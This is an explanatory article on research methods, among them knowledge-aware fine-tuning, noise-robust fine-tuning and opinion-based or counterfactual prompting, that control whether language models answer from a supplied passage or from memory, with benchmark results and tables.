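# Fine-tuning and prompting methods that set how strongly language models defer to context

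## What it means for a model to defer to context

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and in doing so it absorbs enough facts to answer many questions without further information. Most chatbots and search assistants also give the model text to read before it answers, such as a web page, a contract or a set of medical notes. This text is called the context, or the passage. The passage and the training usually lead to the same answer. When they don't, the model has to give one of the two answers or decline, and it defers to context to the extent that it gives the passage's answer.

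Developers can shift this balance with further training or with the wording of the prompt. The right direction depends on the task. A tool that summarizes a lease should report its terms, however odd they are, but a tool that looks up drug doses should not repeat a misprint. Both needs can arise in one conversation. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who supplies a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, which the model should take from the text. If the user then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model needs to draw on what it learned elsewhere.

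### Two sources for one answer

Passages often reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search component called the retriever picks documents that seem to match it from a collection. Software puts the chosen text into the prompt next to the question, and the language model, here called the generator or reader, writes the answer. Commercial chatbots already worked this way when Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) noted in *ClashEval* that ChatGPT used Bing and Gemini used Google Search.

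A retrieved page can closely match the query and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues point to headlines about Google's AI summaries telling people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza, presumably because the retriever had returned satirical or mistaken pages. A page can also be on the right subject without containing the answer.

The other source is parametric knowledge, or memory, which is whatever the model can state without a passage. "Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Memory can be wrong, and it goes out of date. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked six models about events later than their training data, with no passage to read, and they answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions correctly.

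A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage in the prompt supports one answer and what the model learned in training supports another. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a passage naming Elon Musk as the owner and CEO of Twitter, then asked who the CEO was. The model answered Jack Dorsey, which had been true when its training data ended. The passage was right in this case, but a passage can also be wrong when the model's memory is right, and the conflict alone doesn't show which source is correct.

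One question can carry the rest of the explanation. It comes from Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*: which country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania? The answer is Ukraine, and suppose that the model can produce it from memory. The question can arrive in four situations:

- With a true passage, which lists Ukraine's seven neighbors, Belarus and Romania among them.
- With a counterfactual passage, the same text with "Ukraine" changed to "Brazil", so that it now supports a false answer.
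- With an irrelevant passage, in this case a few lines about a Hindu epic.
- With no passage.

The lines about the epic are easy to recognize as irrelevant because they have nothing to do with borders. Irrelevant passages are harder to recognize when they share the question's topic. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) asked how British art had survived in Normandy and supplied a passage about Norman art surviving in Britain, mostly as stonework and metalwork. A standard model answered with stonework and metalwork. Li and colleagues therefore count a passage as relevant only if it entails an answer to the question, even if it shares the question's topic and names.

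### Four target policies

Whether a model defers too much or too little to context depends on what it should do in each situation. Researchers have aimed at four different policies, and much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from comparing results across policies.

| Policy | True passage | Counterfactual passage | Irrelevant passage | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the passage | Ukraine | Brazil | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
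| Follow the passage only when relevant | Ukraine | Brazil | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Follow the source the user names: passage | Ukraine | Brazil | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Follow the source the user names: memory | Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Give the true answer | Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |

A model can defer to context by always following the passage it is given. Zhou and colleagues want this behavior for tasks such as reading comprehension and information extraction, where the goal is to report what a document contains. If the document lacks the answer, the model should abstain, even if it could answer from memory. Neeman and colleagues likewise want the model to abstain when the passage is empty, but they soften the rule by training it to give both an answer from the passage and one from memory.

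**Follow the passage only when relevant.** Retraining is expensive, so Li and colleagues want a model to put a relevant passage above its memory. Someone can then correct an outdated fact by placing the correction in the prompt. When the passage is irrelevant or missing, the model should fall back on its remembered answer, even if that answer is wrong. Li and colleagues score these two behaviors separately, as controllability and robustness. For example, a model that remembers Moldova, which borders Romania but not Belarus, should still answer Moldova when it gets the lines about the epic.

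Minder and colleagues test whether a model can **follow the source the user names**. They add a short instruction to the prompt, either to ignore the context or to listen only to it, and count an example as correct only if the model gets the right answer under both instructions. Every passage in their setup supplies some answer to the question, so the two abstentions in the table extend their rule to cases they did not define.

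**Giving the true answer** means using the passage when it is right and the model's own memory when the passage is wrong. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this goal situated faithfulness. In the question about Ukraine, it gives the same answer as always using memory, because the model's memory is correct. The two policies differ when the model remembers Moldova and the passage correctly says Ukraine. A user who names memory as the source should then get Moldova, whereas the truth policy calls for Ukraine.

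The truth policy is the most attractive of the four on paper, and also the only one that a model can fail through no fault in how it weighs its sources. If the passage is false and memory is wrong too, the right answer is nowhere to be had. Huang and colleagues build this limit into their score, which averages accuracy with true passages, Acc_t, and accuracy with false ones, Acc_f:

SF = (Acc_t + Acc_f) / 2

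Acc_t can reach 100%, but Acc_f cannot exceed the share of questions the model answers correctly from memory. A model that knows 60% of the answers can therefore score at most (100% + 60%) / 2 = 80%, however well it chooses between context and memory.

In practice, the policies differ in who is responsible for the truth of the passage. Under the two policies that put a relevant passage first, whoever supplies the text is responsible, which seems reasonable for a company's own manual but much less so for the open web. Letting the user name the source leaves the decision to the user, which helps only if the user can tell in advance which source is better. The truth policy leaves the judgment to the model, which may have little to go on besides one document and a memory of unknown quality.

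### One edited passage, two scores

If a model reads the edited passage and answers "Brazil", the answer is correct in a test of context faithfulness, because it matches the passage, but wrong in a test of factual accuracy. The two tests use the same passage and question and differ only in their answer keys. By convention, a passage is called counterfactual when the answer key matches it, and false when the answer key gives the true answer. A model's false-answer adoption is the rate at which it gives the planted answer in a test of factual accuracy.

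In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) count an answer as correct when it matches the passage, even if the passage is false. For one part of the test, they took about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no passage. When given the invented evidence, it chose the option the passage supported only 47.5% of the time, which Ming and colleagues report as a shortfall. People who read the same kind of passage found the supported option 95% of the time.

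In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues treat it as a failing, which they call context bias, when a model gives up its own correct answer for a wrong one in the passage. They took passages that answered 1,294 questions, on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the answers by amounts from slight to absurd. When GPT-4o's own answer had been right and the passage was wrong, the model took the passage's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so in 31.3% of such cases, so it scores better.

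So GPT-4o seems to defer too little to context in one test and too much in the other. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the tests use different passages and prompts. Ming and colleagues told the model to use only the context, so following the passage also meant following the user's instructions, while Wu and colleagues used a standard RAG prompt. Still, a developer who trained GPT-4o to score higher on the counterfactual part of *FaithEval* would have good reason to worry that its *ClashEval* score might get worse.

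The model's instructions do not always determine which answer counts as correct. Lai and Huang score against the true answer even when the prompt tells the model to put the passage first, so a model that obeys the prompt and reads a false passage is marked wrong. This scoring is a fair measure of how the answer affects a user who relies on it, but a poor measure of whether the model followed its instructions. The difference matters a good deal in medicine, where following the supplied evidence may conflict with safety. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues built a set of clinical questions with counterfactual trial evidence to study such cases.

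Either kind of test is easy to game when used alone. A model can do very well on counterfactual passages by copying an answer out of any text, and well on false ones by ignoring all text. Wu and colleagues avoid the second problem by also including questions where the passage is right and the model is wrong. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) addresses the first by pairing each passage that answers a question, including counterfactual ones, with a nearly identical version that lacks the key information, so blind copying no longer works.

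### Entity substitution and the memorization ratio

Much of this testing goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which used a method called entity substitution. Software finds questions whose answer is a named person, place, organization, date or number, then replaces that answer wherever it appears in the passage. In the basic version, the replacement is another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In the paper's example, "Germany" becomes "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany."

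At the time of the study, the main worry was that models would ignore the passage. Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a Google model, after training it to answer questions that people had typed into Google Search. It rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. On questions like those in training, the tendency to repeat memorized answers rose steeply from the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, to the largest, with 11 billion.

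To measure that tendency, Longpre and colleagues defined the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the rate at which the model gives the original, remembered answer after the swap, and p_s is the rate at which it gives the substituted one. If a model answers 100 questions with 30 remembered answers, 60 substituted answers and 10 that match neither, then M_R = 30 / (30 + 60), or one third. A model that always followed the passage would score 0.

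The ratio leaves out the 10 other answers, so it can mislead. A second model with 10 remembered answers, 20 substituted ones and 70 others would also score one third, although it followed the passage a third as often. The ratio is best read alongside p_s. A low ratio may also mean that the model remembered few of the answers in the first place. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage in view, but it may not have been able to answer them without one. One of their T5 models had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. Zhou and colleagues later kept only questions that their models could answer without a passage.

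Swapping a name also leaves the rest of the text unchanged, which can make the passage absurd. A model has some reason to doubt a passage implying that Brazil borders Poland, for example. A fluent account written from scratch around a plausible alternative gives fewer such clues. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that models held to memory in 47% of cases under entity substitution. It compares this with later work by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed fluent counter-evidence 96% of the time, and attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The models in the later work were also newer, so the wording of the passage may not explain the whole gap. Either way, results from entity substitution are a weak guide to how a current model treats a well-written false document.

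### How developers shift the balance

Four techniques are common. Developers can use each of them for any of the target policies, because they decide which answer to mark as right. For the passage about Brazil, they mark "Brazil" if they want faithfulness to the passage and "Ukraine" if they want truth.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For example, the input might be the edited passage and the question, and the desired output "Brazil". Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the desired output more probable given that input.

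Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and teaches the model to favor the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a separate model to score them. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compares a preference-trained model with one fine-tuned on the same prompts and preferred responses, but without the rejected responses.

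In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training. A scoring rule or a second model gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People have to decide what earns a reward, but they don't have to write ideal answers in advance.

Demonstrations are worked examples placed in the prompt before the real question. For instance, a prompt might give the passage about war on Taiwan with the answer "Taiwan", then the passage about Brazil with the question about borders. The model tends to continue the pattern. Minder and colleagues used examples from the same training set for both fine-tuning and demonstrations. Demonstrations don't change the model's parameters or require access to them, but they take up room in every prompt. Zhou and colleagues used at most 16 at a time.

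## Fine-tuning on counterfactual and irrelevant passages

Li and colleagues at Google designed knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) to train models to follow a passage only when it is relevant. KAFT is supervised fine-tuning on question answering, with two extra kinds of example mixed in. Some examples contain a counterfactual passage, and the model learns to give the false answer that the passage supports. Others contain an irrelevant passage, and the model learns to give the answer it gave before fine-tuning, when it saw no passage.

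Editing a model's parameters to correct one fact can disturb unrelated ones. Li and colleagues instead put the correction in the prompt. Drawing on psychology, they compare the model's parameters to long-term memory, which holds what a person has learned over the years. They compare its activations, the temporary values the network computes while processing a prompt, to working memory, which holds what a person needs for the current task. If a passage can reliably control the activations, the parameters can stay as they are.

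KAFT trains a fixed order of priority:

relevant passage > memory > irrelevant passage

Existing models broke this order in both places. Li and colleagues asked, for example, which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, and supplied a biography edited so that Waters reunited with his "Rolling Stones" bandmates. T5 answered "Pink Floyd" both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but "The Rolling Stones" after KAFT. On the question about British art in Normandy, where the standard model had copied "stonework and metalwork" from an irrelevant passage, the KAFT model answered "In museums". That answer isn't very good, but it meets the policy's only requirement here, which is that it not come from the passage.

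### From the rule to a training example

Write M for the original model, M' for the fine-tuned one, q for the question and c for the passage. The training targets are then:

If c is relevant: M'(c + q) = a

If c is irrelevant or missing: M'(c + q) = M(q)

The plus sign means placing the passage and the question together in one prompt. The answer a is the one the passage supports, and M(q) is the original model's answer without a passage; either may be wrong. The prompt has no label showing which case applies, so the model has to infer it from the text.

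Using M(q) as the target, even though the true answer is available, teaches the model only to disregard the irrelevant passage. For example, the model that remembers Moldova as the country bordering Belarus and Romania is trained to answer "Moldova" after a few lines about a Hindu epic. Training it to give the true answer, "Ukraine", would teach it a new fact, but also that the right answer can have nothing to do with the passage.

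Li and colleagues collected these remembered answers by prompting each original model with a few solved questions. For most models, the prompts included some questions the model usually got wrong, with "I don't know" or a question mark as the answer, to encourage it to abstain rather than guess. They recorded every abstention as "unsure" and used that as the target too.

Counterfactual examples took more work to make. One starts with a question asking in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. The answer is Hungary, and the passage reports a meeting there on 25 February 1991. Li and colleagues gave the 11-billion-parameter T5 a prompt that opens "Let's play a game of writing fake answers", lists several questions with a real and a fake answer each (such as Germany and Somalia for the country the US fought in the First World War), and ends with the Warsaw Pact question,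 its real answer and a blank for the fake one. T5 filled in "Russia". Software then discarded any invented answer that was too long or too close to the real one, and replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia". The finished example pairs a passage in which the pact's ministers met in Russia with the target "Russia (from context)".

The model learns to write the words in brackets as part of its answer. After an irrelevant passage the target ends in "(irrelevant context)", and with no passage it ends in "(empty context)". Li and colleagues added these labels to make the output easier to interpret. Someone who reads "Russia (from context)" knows to check the document, whereas a wrong answer marked "(irrelevant context)" points to the model's memory as the source of the error. The labels also test whether the model can distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones. On 1,000 questions,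 half of them with a relevant passage, the T5 model's relevance labels had 84% precision and 98% recall. If "relevant" is the class being scored, the model mislabeled about 93 of the 500 irrelevant passages but only about 10 of the 500 relevant ones.

### Data, baselines and scores

The examples came from four public datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, including questions that human annotators marked as unanswerable from the paragraph. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with retrieved pages, and T-REx supplies fill-in-the-blank statements of fact. QASC has multiple-choice science questions that require combining two statements, and it contributed no counterfactual passages. The irrelevant passages included easy ones picked at random and hard ones on the same subject as the question but without its answer. The datasets provided about 207,000 relevant and 246,000 irrelevant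 examples in total. Based on the published sampling weights, only about one in twenty of the examples the model saw had a counterfactual passage.

Li and colleagues trained T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters and Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion. They left out smaller T5 models because these responded too poorly to prompts to test what knowledge they stored. Training the largest PaLM model took 12,190 hours on Google's TPU v4 chips.

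They compared KAFT with several alternatives:

- The pretrained model, with no fine-tuning.
- Noisy fine-tuning, which uses the true answer as the target whether or not the passage contains it. Most question-answering datasets work this way.
- Relevant-only fine-tuning, which drops every irrelevant and counterfactual passage. Longpre and colleagues had found that it makes models follow passages more.
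- UnifiedQA v2, an 11-billion-parameter model based on T5 and trained on 20 question-answering datasets.
- KAFT without the counterfactual passages.

The controllability test used edited TriviaQA passages and included only questions that all five pretrained models could answer from memory, so that every passage contradicted something the model had learned. An answer counted as following the passage if it contained more than 80% of the words in the invented answer, not counting common words such as "the".

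The robustness test used the SQuAD 2.0 questions that annotators had marked as unanswerable from the passage. A model passed if fewer than half of the words in its answer appeared in the passage. This rule is lenient because it checks only that the answer did not come from the passage, not that it matches the model's memory, so a model could pass by making up an answer.

### What the training changed

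After KAFT, PaLM 540B gave the counterfactual answer 24 times as often as after noisy fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on ordinary passages. The ratio is this high partly because the noisily fine-tuned model rarely gave that answer. It did so for at most about 4% of the counterfactual passages, since the KAFT model's rate cannot exceed 100%. KAFT was the only fine-tuning method that consistently beat the pretrained models on this test.

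Robustness was 6 times that of noisy fine-tuning and 1.6 times that of the pretrained model, so noisy fine-tuning had cut PaLM 540B's robustness to roughly a quarter of its pretrained level. Relevant-only fine-tuning lowered it even more, presumably because it trains the model only on passages that contain the answer.

The same model can ignore relevant passages and also copy from irrelevant ones, probably because the two tests cover different kinds of facts. The controllability test uses facts that every model knew well, so a model can answer from memory. Many of the SQuAD questions are about small details of a paragraph, which the model knows little about, so it takes something from the text.

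To separate the effects of the counterfactual and irrelevant examples, Li and colleagues retrained the larger T5 with the counterfactual examples cut to 20%, 4% and then 0% of their usual rate. Controllability fell sharply, and the same cuts to the irrelevant examples sharply reduced robustness. Each type of example mostly affected its own score, although adding counterfactual passages lowered robustness slightly. UnifiedQA v2, which was trained on more ordinary question-answering data, scored below KAFT on both tests, so more of that data does not replace the counterfactual and irrelevant examples.

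Training a model on false statements may teach it those statements. Li and colleagues tested for this by asking the models the TriviaQA training questions again without a passage and counting how often their answers matched the invented ones. For PaLM 540B, the rate was 0.6% before KAFT and 0.7% after. The largest rise was in the smaller T5, from 6.1% to 7.2%. The rates were above zero before training presumably because a model's own mistakes sometimes match the invented answers. The models seem to have learned to take the answer from the passage without storing it.

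Li and colleagues also reported that larger models ignore the passage more. The first version of their paper, from 2022, describes this in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. The published 2023 version says only that the effect may occur in pretrained models, and that it is especially severe after ordinary fine-tuning. After noisy fine-tuning, PaLM 62B followed 15% of counterfactual passages, while PaLM 540B followed at most 4%.

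### Noisy training data and ignored passages

Developers may get the most use from a result that doesn't require counterfactual passages. Li and colleagues call a training example "context noise" if the target answer doesn't follow from the passage, or if the model must ignore a passage that contains the answer.

Suppose a search for the question about Belarus and Romania returns a page on Ukrainian wheat exports. A simple filter would keep the page as relevant because it contains the word "Ukraine", but nothing on the page answers the question. To answer "Ukraine", the model must rely on memory or guess. If many examples are like this, training rewards the model for ignoring the passage.

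TriviaQA has a lot of this noise because a search system chose its pages. Li and colleagues checked a small sample by hand to estimate how much noise remained after each way of preparing the data. They then measured controllability after training on each version, none of which included counterfactual passages.

| Training data | Estimated noise in TriviaQA passages | Controllability, PaLM 62B | Controllability, T5 11B |
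|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, keeping any page that contains the answer | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, with stricter filters | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, with TriviaQA removed | 0% | 52% | 69% |

The stricter filters also required a page to share words with the question and used a separate model to judge whether the page implied the answer. PaLM 62B's controllability was more than three times as high after fine-tuning on the cleanest data as after fine-tuning on the noisiest.

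These versions differ in more than noise. Noisy fine-tuning also uses the true answer as the target after irrelevant passages, whereas KAFT uses the answer the model remembers. Removing TriviaQA removes a whole dataset along with its noise. The models that never trained on TriviaQA did best, although the test passages were edited from it and leaving it out should, if anything, have hurt. The cleanest comparison is between the loose and strict filters, where only the choice of pages changes. The stricter filter gained 13 points for PaLM but only 3 for T5, and all of these figures come from single training runs, so the T5 difference could easily be chance. Still, the direction is the same in every comparison and the explanation is plausible, so it is worth checking how many retrieved pages contain the answer when fine-tuning a model on them.

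### How far the results carry

All the tests were short-answer questions in English, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had not shown the same control in other tasks, such as following worked examples in a prompt. The test data also closely resemble the training data. The robustness questions come from SQuAD 2.0, which supplied about two thirds of the training examples by weight, and the counterfactual passages were made by entity substitution in both training and testing. The study did not test false documents written from scratch. Results from entity substitution are a weak guide to how models respond to well-written documents, so the 24-fold gain should not be expected to hold for them.

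Applying KAFT to a new model also requires rebuilding part of the data, because M(q) differs for every model. Li and colleagues suggest avoiding this by running the model twice at each training step, once with the irrelevant passage and once without, and training the first answer toward the second. They did not test this, and each such step would require more computation.

The largest gap is that no test required the model to reject a relevant passage because it was false. The controllability test used only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, so the 24-fold gain there is also a 24-fold rise in how often the model adopted false answers. Li and colleagues mention a longer order of priority, in which trusted documents rank above memory and less trusted ones below it, but they did not train a model to follow one.

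Some evidence on other models comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPO*, who needed a baseline for a method of their own and applied KAFT to two open chat models, Llama 2 13B and Baichuan2 7B. Their tests were harder. Each prompt held four documents, of which at most one contained an answer, and a model counted as robust only if it gave its own remembered answer. These are the results for Llama 2, where RGB and KNOT are two collections of questions with counterfactual documents:

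| Test set | Follows the passage, before KAFT | After | Robust, before KAFT | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 52.7% | 65.7% | 12.0% | 34.3% |
| RGB | 69.0% | 73.5% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| KNOT | 49.7% | 62.2% | 21.7% | 24.5% |

KAFT improved both scores in every test, so the method is not limited to Google's models. But robustness rose by 22 points on SQuAD 2.0, one of KAFT's original sources, and by less than 5 on the other two datasets. On RGB, a carefully worded prompt without any training made Llama 2 follow the passage exactly as often as KAFT did, but the prompt lowered robustness to 19.5%.

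Zhang and colleagues improved on these numbers with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. For Llama 2 on SQuAD 2.0, most of the improvement came from the supervised fine-tuning, which used their own data, built from the same four-document prompts. That stage alone reached 76.0% for following the passage and 42.9% for robustness. KAFT's original examples, or at least Zhang and colleagues' version of them, seem to have been too easy for realistic retrieval.

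### Fine-tuning on a thousand questions

KAFT's data contained hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked whether a thousand would be enough if the only aim was to stop irrelevant passages from making answers worse. Llama 2 13B, prompted with worked examples but no passage, correctly answered 29.6% of a sample from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its accuracy fell to 22.0% when it was given a random passage and the worked examples included retrieved text.

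Their recipe is simple. For each training question they ran a Google search and picked, with equal probability, the top result, a result from near the bottom of the first ten, or the top result for some other question. The target was the correct answer in every case. They trained Llama 2 13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, which took no more than three and a half hours on one graphics processor. For comparison, they trained other copies with no passages or with top results only. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly:

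| Passages in training | Tested with no passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Top results only | not tested | 46.3 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
| Mixture | not tested | 45.7 | 37.9 | 33.8 |

After training on the mixture, the model was barely less accurate with a random passage than with no passage, and a good passage still raised its accuracy by over 11 points. Training on top results alone gave about the same accuracy when the search returned good passages, but left the model more vulnerable to bad ones. Llama 2 70B, which is more than five times larger but did not have this training, did better from memory, at 38.4%. With the top search result, however, its best score under any prompt was 42.4%, lower than the smaller trained model's.

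Yoran and colleagues did the same for questions that take several steps, such as where the father of Isabella of Bourbon died. The model breaks the question into parts and searches for each, so one bad page can cause errors in all the later steps. Training on about 500 questions was enough to bring accuracy with random passages to within a point of accuracy without them on each of two such datasets.

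The results on new data were more mixed. A version trained on both multi-step datasets was tested on Bamboogle, a set of 120 questions it had not trained on. With random passages, it scored 43.6%, compared with at most 39.5% for the untrained model under any ordinary prompt. With good passages, it scored 64.7%, less than the 68.9% the untrained model reached. The sample is small, but the scores suggest that resistance to random text carried over to new questions while the better use of good text did not.

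This recipe trains the model toward the correct answer whatever the passage contains. Li and colleagues call this noisy fine-tuning, and in their KAFT experiments it made models ignore passages that contradicted memory. Yoran and colleagues took a partial precaution by dropping single-step questions that GPT-3 could not answer without a passage, so as not to train the model to make things up. But GPT-3 was a different and much larger model, and it may have known many answers that Llama 2 13B did not. Yoran and colleagues never tested counterfactual passages, so their accuracy figures don't show whether their model would still accept a correction from a document.

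Their error analysis also shows a weakness in KAFT's robustness score. When a low-ranked page caused the untrained model to make a mistake on Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the page 77% of the time, compared with only 37% for random passages. Most mistakes caused by random passages were therefore not copied from the text, and a test that checks only for copied words would miss them.

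For developers who cannot train their model, Yoran and colleagues tried a small separate model that checks whether the passage supports the proposed answer. If it finds no support, the system answers without the passage. This protected well against random passages but also discarded many useful ones. On one multi-step dataset, accuracy with the top search result fell from 56.0% to 39.9%.

### What newer models change

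Li and colleagues used pretrained versions of T5 and PaLM, without the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Researchers have since tested their claim about size several times on other models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Larger models did answer from memory more often. The rank correlation between size and the share of remembered answers was 0.53 across six kinds of fact.

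This is partly because small models have memorized fewer facts. The smaller ones could not name the author of a single book in the test, even without a conflict, so they had no memorized answer to compete with the prompt. That explanation doesn't apply to KAFT's test, which included only facts that every model had memorized. Fouilhé and colleagues also found competition between memory and prompt for capitals and official languages, which most models had learned well.

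Other factors can outweigh size, though. Chatbot training lowered the share of remembered answers by 13 percentage points on average in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral 3. Rephrasing the question alone could change the share by 80 points or more in a single model. All 31 models were more likely to follow the false claim when the context was a fluent passage supporting it rather than a single sentence.

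As models grow, false text may also influence them less while irrelevant text influences them more. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how much a word's appearance in the prompt raises the model's score for that word as the answer. Between a model with 111 million parameters and one with 13 billion, this boost fell from 9.69 to 2.30 for false statements about the question but rose from 0.82 to 1.97 for random, unrelated words. These results suggest that larger models are harder to correct and no better at ignoring irrelevant text, which is close to what Li and colleagues found.

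The evidence is less clear for Qwen3. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the boost from counterfactual statements rose slightly with size in that family, whereas Fouilhé and colleagues found that the shift toward memory was especially strong there. The results may disagree because one study measures the probability of a whole response and the other measures a choice between two answers. It would be safest to treat the size effect as a tendency and check for it in each model.

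Irrelevant text remains a problem for much stronger models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting material to 11 benchmarks that cover retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 77.8 without the added material, 70.8 with a random document in the prompt, and 48.0 with text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

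Lee and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning as a remedy, using a dataset of questions mixed with distractors. Across two models and three kinds of distractor, fine-tuning lowered the average score in five of six cases. Qwen3 4B dropped from 24.6 to 16.7 on the benchmarks with look-alike distractors. They attribute this to forgetting, meaning the new training damaged abilities the model already had.

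Their result is consistent with that of Yoran and colleagues, who trained and tested mainly on the same few question-answering datasets and would not have noticed a loss in mathematics or tool use. But it means that the 2023 recipe is risky for a general-purpose model, and that a developer who uses it should also test the model on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning did better on the same benchmarks. Qwen3 4B's score rose from 24.6 to 33.4 when the model was rewarded for picking out the helpful text as well as for the final answer.

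## Opinion-based prompts, instructions and counterfactual demonstrations

A developer who uses a model through a provider's servers often cannot change its parameters, but can always change the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested how close changing the prompt alone could bring a model to always following the passage it was given. They used text-davinci-003, a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They varied both the wording around the passage and question and the worked examples placed before them.

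### One question in five prompts

One test question is who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51. GPT-3.5 could give the correct answer, Lady Gaga, without a passage. The passage supplied with the question describes the 2017 show in Houston, but with her name replaced by "Bosco". The edit is a little clumsy, because the text still mentions songs from Lady Gaga's album *Joanne*.

| Prompt | What GPT-3.5 received | Its answer |
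|---|---|---|
| Base | *passage* Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? | Lady Gaga |
| Attributed | *passage* Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 based on the given text? | Lady Gaga |
| Instruction-based | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. *passage* Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? | Lady Gaga |
| Opinion-based | Bob said, "*passage*" Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 in Bob's opinion? | Bosco |
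| Opinion plus instruction | The instruction, then the opinion-based prompt | Bosco |

A language model wrote the instruction through automatic prompt engineering (APE). In this method, the model sees a few examples with the desired answers and proposes instructions that might produce them. Software then keeps the instruction that scores best on a set of questions reserved for this purpose. The selected instruction is surprisingly bland and doesn't tell the model to prioritize the passage over its memory.

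The opinion-based prompt presents the passage as a narrator's statement and the question as one about what the narrator thinks. Zhou and colleagues named the narrator Bob throughout but note that other names would work.

### Finding similar demonstrations

A counterfactual demonstration pairs a passage containing a false fact with the answer that follows from that passage. It does in the prompt roughly what KAFT's counterfactual examples do in training.

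Zhou and colleagues built a pool of such examples from the training data and chose different ones for each test question, using a method called KATE. RoBERTa, a small language model that others had trained to compare the meanings of sentences, turns the test question and its passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It does the same for every example in the pool. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

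cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The closer two texts are in meaning, the closer this value should be to 1. The highest-scoring examples go into the prompt before the test question, as many as fit, up to 16. For the Super Bowl question, good matches might be other questions about concerts, each with a wrong performer in the passage and that same performer as the answer. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also ran the test with ordinary demonstrations, chosen the same way from unedited examples.

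The method requires a pool of labeled questions with edited passages. Here the pool came from the same datasets as the test questions, and its passages were edited in the same way. The results therefore don't show whether these demonstrations would help with other kinds of documents.

### What the prompts changed

The main test was reading comprehension, using only the 2,773 questions from Natural Questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. A second test was relation extraction, in which the model reads a text and chooses from a list the relation between two named entities. To create a conflict, Zhou and colleagues took a passage about two other entities with a different relation and replaced their names with the original ones. For example, a sentence about someone who works for a company might become one about Bill Gates and Microsoft.

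These are GPT-3.5's results. A lower memorization ratio means that the model kept to its remembered answers less often.

| Prompt | Memorization ratio, reading comprehension | Gave the passage's answer, reading comprehension | Memorization ratio, relation extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2% | 59.0% | 22.5% |
| Attributed | 16.6% | 71.9% | 24.6% |
| Instruction-based | 17.7% | 74.2% | 17.1% |
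| Opinion-based | 11.0% | 79.4% | 20.5% |
| Opinion plus instruction | 9.1% | 79.1% | 15.9% |
| Base, ordinary demonstrations | 53.3% | 43.3% | 20.6% |
| Base, counterfactual demonstrations | 7.0% | 86.9% | 14.8% |
| Opinion plus instruction, counterfactual demonstrations | 3.0% | 90.9% | 11.6% |

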